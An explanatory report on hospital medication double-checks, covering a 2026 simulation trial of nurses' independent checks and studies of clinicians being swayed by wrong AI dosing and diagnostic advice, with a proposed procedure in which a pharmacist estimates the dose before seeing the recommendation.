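Nurses on the wards rarely checked independently, so researchers had to arrange independent checks themselves. In a trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. In each, two nurses gave sets of drugs using both single-checking and independent double-checking. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and the drug sets, and they seeded the sets with errors to measure how many the nurses would find. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error and detected 72.2% overall.

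| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Double-checking found 11% more errors than single-checking after the researchers adjusted for other factors (adjusted ratio 1.11), though the confidence interval runs from almost no benefit to 21% more. Double-checking also took 4.96 minutes longer for each set of drugs (95% confidence interval 2.10 to 7.83).

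Only the experienced nurses found more errors with a double check than alone. Working alone, they had found fewer errors than the early-career nurses, so they had more room to improve. The early-career nurses found slightly fewer errors with a double check, although that difference could easily be chance. A hospital that pairs two newly qualified nurses at night shouldn't assume that the second one adds much protection.

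The researchers also looked for social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a task is shared. They compared each nurse's detection when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Early-career nurses detected 26.0% more when alone. If their single-check rate was 73.0%, their rate as first checkers was roughly 58%, and the second nurse raised the pair's rate to only 67.0%.

Westbrook, who also led this trial, writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. This figure describes individual nurses, so it is consistent with the higher detection rate for double-checking. A pair can detect more errors than a nurse checking alone even if each member detects fewer, because both have to miss an error for it to go undetected.

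The trial is the best available test of independent checking, but its results may not fully apply to real wards. Errors were far more common than in real work, where a nurse may check hundreds of correct doses before finding a dangerous one, and attention may fade. The nurses also worked in children's hospitals. They overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards, so a hospital that simply writes the procedure into its policy may get the 1% found in Sydney.

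### Why two nurses miss the same error

In the trial, a single check missed 33.7% of errors, and pairs of nurses missed 22.3%. People usually argue for a second check by multiplying probabilities. If one nurse misses an error with probability *m*, and a second nurse's misses are unrelated to the first's, both miss it with probability *m* × *m*. Pairs in the trial would then have missed 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%, of errors, about half the rate observed.

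A correlation, *r*, can describe the difference. It is 0 if the two nurses' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors:

chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The trial's figures give 0.223 = 0.114 + *r* × 0.337 × 0.663, so *r* is about 0.49. When the first nurse misses an error, the second also misses it about 66% of the time (0.223 ÷ 0.337), compared with 34% if their misses were unrelated.

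This calculation assumes that a pair scored a detection when either nurse found the error, and the results fit that assumption. If both nurses had to find it, a pair could never score higher than its weaker member, so both nurses would have had to do better in pairs than alone to reach 77.7%. The first checkers did worse in pairs.

Part of the apparent correlation probably comes from reduced effort. If both nurses in a pair are 10% less likely to find an error than when alone (Westbrook's figure), each finds about 59.7% of errors and misses 40.3%, and two unrelated checks would miss 16.3%. That accounts for nearly half of the gap between 11.4% and 22.3%, and the correlation needed to explain the rest falls to about 0.25. This estimate is rough because the trial measured reduced effort in the first checker only.

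Early-career nurses missed 27.0% of errors alone and 33.0% with a double check. Correlation between the two nurses' misses can't explain this increase by itself, because if each nurse performed as well as when alone, the pair would miss no more errors than either nurse does. Either the nurses performed worse in pairs or the difference was due to chance.

The same loss of effort has occurred in other fields. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Participants checked less when they had a partner. In one experiment, they checked so much less that two people together did not cover a significantly larger share of the system's decisions than one person alone.

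Some errors are also harder for everyone to catch. If half of the errors are easy and nurses miss 10% of them, and the other half are hard and nurses miss 57.4% of them, the average miss rate is still 33.7%. But two nurses working in separate rooms with full effort would now both miss 17.0% of all errors, because the hard ones are more likely to get past both. Pfeiffer (2020) notes that noise, like a confusing label, can also affect both people, and separate logins remove neither the noise nor the difficulty of the hard errors.

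In an earlier and much smaller simulation at a UK children's hospital, 21 nurses missed 27 of 76 seeded problems (36%) when checking alone and 5 of 42 (12%) when checking in pairs. The rate for pairs is close to the 13% expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated (36% × 36%). But with only 42 chances, the true rate for pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%, so this result doesn't conflict with the 22.3% in the newer trial.

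### Where "up to 95%" comes from

ISMP's case for double checks rests on studies that found much higher detection rates. They differ in who checked and what was wrong.

| Setting and year | Type of error | Found with a second check | Found with a single check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensing, 1998 | Dispensing errors | 95% | No comparison |
| Pharmacy orders and medication carts, 2001 | Artificial errors | 95% | No comparison |
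| Anaesthesia, 2004 | Drug errors | 58% | No comparison |
| Second nurse with a checklist, 2010 | Wrong patient | 15% without a prompt, 80% with one | No comparison |
| Emergency and intensive care nurses, 2018 | Wrong dose for weight | 33% | 9% |
| Emergency and intensive care nurses, 2018 | Wrong vial | 100% | 54% |

Both 95% figures come from checks of dispensing and pharmacy work, where a person can compare a finished product with a written order. A nurse at the bedside also has to deal with the patient, the pump and interruptions. The type of error matters at least as much as the setting. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, every pair that double-checked found the wrong vial, but only a third found the wrong dose. When the order is for hydromorphone, a second nurse is therefore more likely to notice a vial of morphine than a tenfold error in the volume.

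ISMP calculates that a second check could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%, assuming the second person catches 95% of the errors the first person misses. In the 2026 trial, adding a second nurse reduced missed errors from 33.7% to 22.3%, a cut of about a third. The same cut would lower the error rate in ISMP's example to 6.6%. A hospital planning a bedside check of doses should use a figure closer to the trial's, because the trial tested nurses doing that task and compared double checks with single checks.

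### Keeping the check or replacing it

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. Three of its 13 studies were of good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced actual harm, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished primed checks from independent ones. Nurses did between 52% and 97% of the checks their hospitals required.

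PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that all seven studies that compared error rates had found fewer errors with double checks. Most of those differences could still be small enough to be due to chance. The direction is encouraging, but the review considered most of the studies weak, and seven studies with similar flaws could all err in the same direction.

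Some hospitals have dropped compulsory checks. Westbrook cites Konwinski and colleagues, who followed 4,417 children over 40 months in a US intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. This is reassuring about everyday errors, but a single unit is too small to rule out a rise in rare fatal ones, which are the main reason for double-checking these drugs.

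The coming English feasibility study will test a middle course, which Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) call a "supported single check" in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*. A nurse prepares and checks the drug independently, and asks a colleague only about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation. Wards would encourage this for newly qualified and temporary staff. As with the optional checks in Sydney, which this resembles, the colleague can be primed. "What volume do you get for 0.2 mg?" is a better question than "It's 0.1 mL, isn't it?" because the second suggests an answer.

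In Australia, Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a programme, funded with A$5 million, to replace double checks with stronger single checks at ten hospitals, which could release more than 500,000 nursing hours a year. The announcement calls the change safe for children, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Sydney study is a good reason to stop primed checks of low-risk drugs. The trial gives a hospital some reason to keep an independent check for a few drugs, such as intravenous hydromorphone, if it can spare an experienced nurse and about five more minutes.

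### Signs that a check is failing

A record with two signatures can look the same whether the second nurse recalculated the dose or only typed a password, but the time between the signatures can help show which happened. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 7.9 minutes checking an intravenous dose and 5.5 minutes checking other doses. If the second signature regularly follows the first within seconds, the second nurse probably did not open the order, calculate the volume and read the syringe in between.

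But signature times can mislead. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of how nurses work around electronic medication systems, describes nurses who gave drugs from a printed copy of the record and signed the electronic one before or after. Two nurses might do a proper check at the bedside and then sign together at a desk, leaving only a short gap between their signatures. A long gap doesn't prove the check was good either, because the first nurse may have spent the time looking for a colleague. If the record system logs who opened each order, a manager can also see whether the second nurse opened the order before signing.

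The number of recorded corrections can also indicate whether the checks are working. In the earlier example of 10,000 doses and 200 errors a year, a second check as effective as the one in the trial would catch about 23 errors that a single nurse would have missed. If a ward that size records no disagreements in a year, either the checks aren't finding errors or staff are correcting them without recording them.

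Asking staff can quickly reveal problems with how checks are done. In the English survey, only 4% of medication safety officers said that checks in their trust always followed policy, while 33% said "some of the time". A manager can ask a few nurses what they compare when they act as second checker. If their answers differ, or if they mention only the syringe, the next step is to watch some checks and note who speaks first and whether the second nurse looks at the order.

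## Checking a recommendation that came from AI

An AI recommendation can bias both people doing a double check. If the prescriber and the pharmacist have both read "hydromorphone 2 mg by vein" on a screen, with a plausible reason underneath, their checks are no longer independent, even if they never speak. Both start from the same dose, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

An explanation can lead both of them to the same wrong conclusion. Suppose the software adds, "Patient has previously received hydromorphone 2 mg." A careful pharmacist opens the old medication list, finds hydromorphone 2 mg and concludes that the software was right. The statement is true, but it omits that the patient took the drug by mouth and has since stopped. A pharmacist who started from the kidney result would already have had a much smaller dose in mind before opening that list.

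### Estimating the dose before seeing the recommendation

At least one checker therefore needs to work out the dose without knowing what the software recommended. The pharmacist is usually the best choice, because the prescriber sees the recommendation on screen and the nurse sees the order late in the process. The check could go as follows.

1. The pharmacist opens a request that shows the patient, drug, route and reason for treatment, but no dose or explanation.
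2. The pharmacist reads the patient's age, weight, latest kidney result, allergies and current drugs in the original entries. An AI summary of the chart won't do, because it may contain the same mistake as the recommendation.
3. Using a drug reference unconnected to the software, the pharmacist writes down an estimate, the highest acceptable dose and anything else the patient needs, such as closer monitoring.
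4. The record system then shows the recommendation and the data behind it. The pharmacist compares each item with the chart, including its units, route and date.
5. If the recommended dose is outside the acceptable range or any item is wrong, the order waits until the pharmacist has spoken to the prescriber.
6. The pharmacist changes the written estimate only because of a fact about the patient, such as an overlooked opioid prescription. The software's preference for a higher dose is not such a fact.

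For the 78-year-old, the pharmacist finds poor kidney function and no regular opioid use, and uses the FDA label's reduced doses to write "0.2 mg, no more than 0.5 mg". The pharmacist then sees the AI's recommendation of 2 mg. This is above the limit, so the order stops before anyone knows what went wrong. Comparing the inputs reveals the cause, an old entry for tablets, which the pharmacist can show the prescriber.

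The reference has to be separate from the AI tool in substance, not only in name. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, now offers hospitals free systemwide deployment within their record systems, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). If a hospital's prescribers take a dose from such a tool and its pharmacists check the dose in the same tool, the check adds little. An old copy of the hydromorphone label would also be a poor reference, because its starting dose is higher than the current one.

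A separate calculation can't catch errors in the chart itself. If someone typed a weight of 80 pounds as 80 kilograms, the software and the pharmacist will both calculate from 80 kilograms. For drugs dosed by weight, somebody has to check the charted weight against the patient or the scales.

### Experiments with wrong doses

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, most closely in a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, they chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, before seeing a dose presented as an AI tool's advice. The researchers had written all the advice themselves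 and had made two of the six recommendations unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the software were about to carry them out automatically. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which the doctor let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, and seeing an unsafe recommendation raised that share to 57%. Some of the requests counted in the 92% therefore probably had nothing to do with spotting a bad dose.

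A doctor can reject a recommendation and still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this drift as

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A prescriber might first think of 0.2 mg of hydromorphone, see a recommendation for 2 mg, reject it as far too much and settle on 0.65 mg. The influence is only 0.25 (0.45 ÷ 1.8), but the dose has more than tripled and is now above the kidney-adjusted range. Step 6 of the procedure is meant to prevent this.

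The 83% is encouraging, but several features of the experiment made bad advice easier to reject. The unsafe doses were extreme, whereas 2 mg of hydromorphone doesn't look extreme to someone who has forgotten that the patient's kidneys are impaired. There was no time pressure, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet evaluated the tool prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, probably a far higher share than on a real ward. All the doctors chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show how much that helped.

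*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses for 16 written sepsis cases. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with an explanation. Fluid doses differed from those chosen without advice by an average of 90 mL an hour with the AI dose, 85 mL with the AI dose and explanation, and 70 mL with other doctors' doses, though the last difference was not statistically significant. Sepsis dosing has no agreed correct answer, so the experiment measured how much advice changed doctors' doses but not whether it led to mistakes.

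Software can also lead clinicians to prescribe a dangerous drug by getting the diagnosis wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Checking the anticoagulant dose would not have caught this, because these patients did not need an anticoagulant. The article also cites an electronic prescribing experiment in which wrong alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

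### Experiments with wrong diagnoses

The randomised trials of automation bias with language models have tested diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each worked through six written cases in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

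Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average covers all six cases, three of which were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training may have helped somewhat, which the trial couldn't test without an untrained group, but trained physicians still scored lower when the advice was flawed.

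Mammogram readers did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' confidence. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
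| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience gave less protection in the dosing experiments. In the London simulation, senior doctors were not significantly better than juniors at stopping unsafe doses, though juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% versus 28%). Easy access to a senior colleague is therefore at least as useful to a hospital as a rule that only senior staff may use the software.

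The radiologists saw the suggestion while reading the image, whereas the doctors in London had already chosen a dose when they saw theirs. That may explain part of the difference between the two experiments' results, but rating an image is also a different task from noticing an extreme dose. A fair test of whether it matters when clinicians see the suggestion would have to use the same task throughout.

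### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Studies disagree on whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, summarise two of them. Yin and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first answer, because they engaged with it more deeply. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who saw the advice second when reading X-rays rarely changed their minds and did worse than those who saw it from the start. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

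However, average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the person doing a safety check should see the software's advice first. When the software is usually right, people who follow it closely will score well on average, and showing the advice first encourages them to follow it. A second check exists for the few cases in which the software is wrong. The reluctance to revise that hurt the veterinary radiologists could help a pharmacist catch those cases, provided that a disagreement leads to a conversation and the pharmacist's figure isn't adopted automatically.

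Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 50 US pharmacists compared images of pills with prescriptions. The AI's assessment was either on screen from the start or appeared only if it contradicted the pharmacist's decision. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct decision, trust in it fell by about 2 points more on a 100-point scale than when the same kind of mistake had been visible from the start. The study measured trust, not how many wrong pills got through, and comparing pill images involves no judgement about dose. No trial has yet tested the order of advice with wrong doses of drugs such as opioids or insulin, so the case for estimating before seeing the AI's recommendation rests on indirect evidence and on the need for the checker's errors to be independent of the AI's.

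Committing to an answer first also does not guarantee that a clinician will keep it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then showed them an AI answer with citations. In 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

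### Whether explanations, citations and confidence scores help

The dosing experiments give little support for the idea that explanations help clinicians see why a recommendation is wrong. In the 2023 experiment, a recommendation with an explanation listing the most influential patient data changed doses no more than the recommendation alone did. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice, so high ratings in a user survey are weak evidence that explanations work.

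The London simulation offered four kinds of explanation, including the predicted effect on mortality and similar past cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. They fixed their eyes on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average against 704), but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The difference for the explanations was small, though with only 19 doctors a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors sensed that a dose was wrong without searching for the reason, which is enough to stop that dose but leaves the faulty input in place for the next one.

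Studies of diagnosis have found similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

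Citations have a stronger effect. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the sources supported the AI's answer, separately from whether they believed the answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, but both the benefit and the harm from its answers were greater when a citation seemed to support them.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
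| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The lower row contains few decisions, and the questions were mostly about diagnosis and treatment in dermatology. Nobody randomised the citations, so a physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. The gap is still large enough that a hospital shouldn't treat a list of references as a safeguard.

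Some evidence favours showing how the software reached its answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reactions to an AI that displayed verifiable use of tools and to a reasoning model that did not. Physicians were less likely to trust wrong outputs, or to distrust right ones, with the tool-using AI. In 50 cases they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of those they also ranked its final answer below another. But the study measured which outputs physicians said they would rely on, and the two systems differed in more than what they displayed. Displaying the steps also helps only if the flaw is visible in them. In the hydromorphone case, every displayed step could be sound and the word "oral" could still be missing.

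*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a warning. The trial randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both cues, the trial can't show which one worked.

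The rating for each case was the average from three language models of different families. Averaging helps when the models don't share the same error. If all three read the same medication list with the route missing, a wrong dose could get a favorable rating, and a checker would have one more reason to accept it. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* that showing the AI's uncertainty raised trust among 30 pharmacists. Higher trust is desirable only if the pharmacists still notice when the software is wrong.

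For a dose, the raw input, with its route and date, is probably still the most useful thing to display. A fluent explanation of why 2 mg suits the patient takes longer to test and is more likely to persuade the checker. Both should appear only after the checker has written an estimate.

### Documented errors in AI drug advice

In September 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison publicised a study of the AI clinical tool OpenEvidence by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool gave wrong dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool, so even a rare error could reach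 many patients.

The two mistakes need different checks. A pharmacist can catch the high dose by comparing it with a drug reference. To catch the misapplied research, someone has to open the cited paper and see which patients, drug and route it covered. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice about the study, describes the errors in summarising sources as the study's most neglected finding.

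Such errors are easy to miss because a clinician who clicks on a reference will almost always find a real paper, often from a well-known journal. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 prompts and could not confirm that any were invented. They did not test whether the papers supported the tool's answers, and Chanda's results suggest that physicians may become less careful once a source looks supportive.

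Bergsbaken and colleagues showed errors on particular drug questions, but this doesn't establish how often such errors occur in daily use. The specific mistakes may also be gone. Their paper was out by June 2026, and in September OpenEvidence released three new models, while its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). But an exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas in the hydromorphone case the software picked the wrong fact from a long record.

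General-purpose AI models may be worse at dosing than clinical tools. In October 2026, Doximity, a clinical AI company, released research in which its own dose-verification tool beat general models, which the company described as full of errors (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). Doximity has an obvious interest in that result, but a larger academic comparison supports the same ranking for medical advice in general. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates.

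More than 80% of the severe errors in that comparison were omissions, in which the AI failed to recommend something the patient needed. A checker who only asks whether the proposed dose is safe can't find an omission, because the missing item isn't on the screen. For an opioid, that item might be closer monitoring. The pharmacist should therefore write down the patient's other needs in step 3.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason not to simply teach staff to reject more recommendations. They randomised the order in which 101 US physicians answered such cases with and without AI. The physicians did better with AI, but they often left out valuable suggestions it had made and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems. An override can therefore harm a patient as well as protect one,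 so the check must allow the pharmacist to accept the software's dose.

### What happens to 100 wrong doses

In this example with invented numbers, software recommends 100 wrong doses and prescribers notice 60 of them. The other 40 become orders and go to a pharmacist, who either checks them against separate sources or reads the software's rationale before checking.

| Wrong doses remaining | Pharmacist works separately | Pharmacist reads the rationale first |
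| --- | --- | --- |
| Software's recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| After the prescriber | 40 | 40 |
| After the pharmacist | 12 | 28 |
| After a nurse checks against the order | 12 | 28 |

The pharmacist who checks separately misses 30% of the 40 errors, which leaves 12. The pharmacist who starts from the rationale misses 70%, which leaves 28. The nurse catches none of the remaining errors in either column, because the syringe matches the order. A record of either pathway would show three people approving the dose.

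The two miss rates are at least plausible. In two studies, doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Chanda's physicians then gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the London doctors failed to stop 17% of extreme doses. Dratsch's radiologists, who could see the AI's suggestion as they read, got between 55% and 80% of the affected mammograms wrong. None of these figures comes from pharmacists checking opioids, so a hospital should use the example for its method and put in its own numbers.

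The pharmacist's 30% miss rate must be the rate for errors that prescribers missed, which are probably harder to catch than average. A pharmacist who misses 30% of all wrong doses in a test might miss a larger share of these 40, just as pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial missed more errors than their separate rates would predict.

Prescribers can also estimate the dose before they see the recommendation. If that cut their misses from 40 to 20, a pharmacist who checked separately would miss 6 wrong doses, and one who read the rationale first would miss 14, close to the 12 in the original example. A hospital without a pharmacist at night could therefore recover much of the protection by hiding the recommendation until the prescriber has entered a dose.

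### The cost of forming a judgement first

Suppose one recommendation in 50 is wrong, so 5,000 recommendations include 100 wrong doses, and a separate estimate takes the pharmacist three extra minutes. Making that estimate for roughly all 5,000 takes about 250 extra hours and stops 16 more wrong doses (28 minus 12), or one for about every 16 hours of extra work. If only one recommendation in 500 is wrong, each extra wrong dose stopped takes about 156 hours.

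The three minutes are a guess, but experiments give some idea of the scale. In the 2023 study, doctors needed 83 seconds for a written case without advice and 79 seconds with an AI dose, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI saved them little time, so asking them to think first would have lost little time. But those cases were already summarised. In the London simulation, where doctors had to examine a chart and a mannequin, a case took 5.4 minutes on average, including time spent looking at the AI's advice and answering the researchers' questions.

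Resolving disagreements also takes time. The London doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, and they chose widely varying doses from identical information. If a pharmacist had to call the prescriber whenever their own dose differed from the recommended one, most calls would concern harmless differences. A written range of acceptable doses avoids many of these calls. With a limit of 0.5 mg for the 78-year-old, a recommendation of 0.3 mg goes ahead even if the pharmacist would have chosen 0.2 mg.

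Waiting for a pharmacist during a cardiac arrest would be more dangerous than most dosing errors, so the hospital can do the independent work for emergencies in advance. Pharmacists can prepare dosing tables for resuscitation drugs, and staff can calculate a child's emergency doses from a measured weight on admission. If the software then recommends a dose outside the table, the team uses the table and looks into the difference afterwards.

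Severe pain is less clear-cut, because delay prolongs suffering but is rarely fatal. If the pharmacist has written 0.2 mg and the software recommends 2 mg, the prescriber can order 0.2 mg at once and settle the disagreement while the nurse watches the patient. Starting low suits an opioid because the patient can be given more later, but it doesn't suit every drug. Some of the unsafe recommendations in London were underdoses.

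All of this depends on staff who can still work out a dose unaided. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement as they introduce AI. The dosing experiments each tested doctors in a single session, so they can't show whether months of accepting recommendations weaken the ability to calculate doses. Concern about losing that ability is still reasonable, particularly for new staff who may never have prescribed without an AI suggestion.

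A pharmacist who had lost skill would still write an estimate before seeing the recommendation, so the check would look the same, but the estimate would be less reliable. If the separate pharmacist's miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, 20 of the 100 wrong doses would remain instead of 12. At 70%, the separate check would catch no more wrong doses than the check that starts from the software's rationale, and it would still take the extra three minutes.

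Estimating the dose before seeing the AI's recommendation gives staff practice, so the procedure partly maintains the skill it requires. But if one experienced pharmacist does all the estimates, only that pharmacist gets the practice. A hospital can rotate the task and have newly qualified prescribers enter their own dose estimate before the recommendation appears, even for drugs that don't need a second check. They will also need to work out doses themselves when the software is down.

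## Using software as the second checker

Software can replace the second person in some checks by making the comparison before the patient receives the dose. Hospitals have long used barcode scanners and dose limits for this, and developers are now adding image recognition and language models. Each method can catch only the errors that show up in the two things it compares.

| Method | What the software compares | Errors it can't detect |
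| --- | --- | --- |
| Barcode scan | Package and wristband with the order | Wrong volume in the syringe, wrong label on the product, bad order |
| Dose limit | Ordered dose with a fixed rule | Dose that is within the limit but wrong for this patient |
| Image recognition | Photograph of tablets or labels with the expected product | Bad order, wrong liquid under a correct label |
| Language model | Order with the patient's notes, results and other drugs | Anything missing from the chart |
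| Automatic approval | Order with criteria for low risk | Dangerous order that meets the criteria |

### Barcodes and dose limits

Barcode scanning has long been used in patient care. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medication errors fell notably after pharmacies and hospitals adopted it, although staff still bypass it, for example with the proxy scans that ISMP wants hospitals to eliminate. In the hydromorphone case, though, the scanner would not stop the 2 mg dose, because the vial would match the order.

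A dose limit checks the order itself. A rule might warn the prescriber whenever a first intravenous dose of hydromorphone exceeds 1 mg, the top of the label's usual range. It would catch the 2 mg order, but it would also warn about patients who need that much because they regularly take opioids. And it would allow 0.8 mg, which is still too much for the 78-year-old. The hospital can add kidney function and opioid use to the rule, but it would then depend on a recent kidney result and an accurate medication list, and the error in this case began with an old medication list.

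Physicians override up to 95% of warnings from fixed rules because so many are irrelevant, according to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The rules still do some good. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which decision support improved physicians' prescribing by 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%).

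### Recognising tablets and vials

Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle of tablets, a pharmacist compares the contents with the prescribed product. Software can do the same from a photograph. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists judged photographs of filled bottles online, 100 with AI help and 100 without. In each set, 24 bottles contained the wrong drug.

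The software flagged 22 of the 24 wrong bottles, a sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) of 92%. It passed 60 of the 76 correct ones, a specificity (the share of correct items it passes) of 79%. It normally identifies pills with 98.46% accuracy, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy so that the pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the software's confidence.

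| Pharmacists' decisions | No AI | AI matches only | AI matches and confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong bottles rejected | 81.2% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Correct bottles rejected | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Correct bottles rejected after a false alarm | – | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The AI figures in the first two rows are averages calculated from the trial's results, weighted by how often the advice was right or wrong. Both versions helped pharmacists catch more wrong bottles, even though the software made many mistakes. Pharmacists who saw the software's confidence caught the most, but they also rejected more correct bottles. They decided faster in most situations, while pharmacists who saw only the matches were no faster than those working alone.

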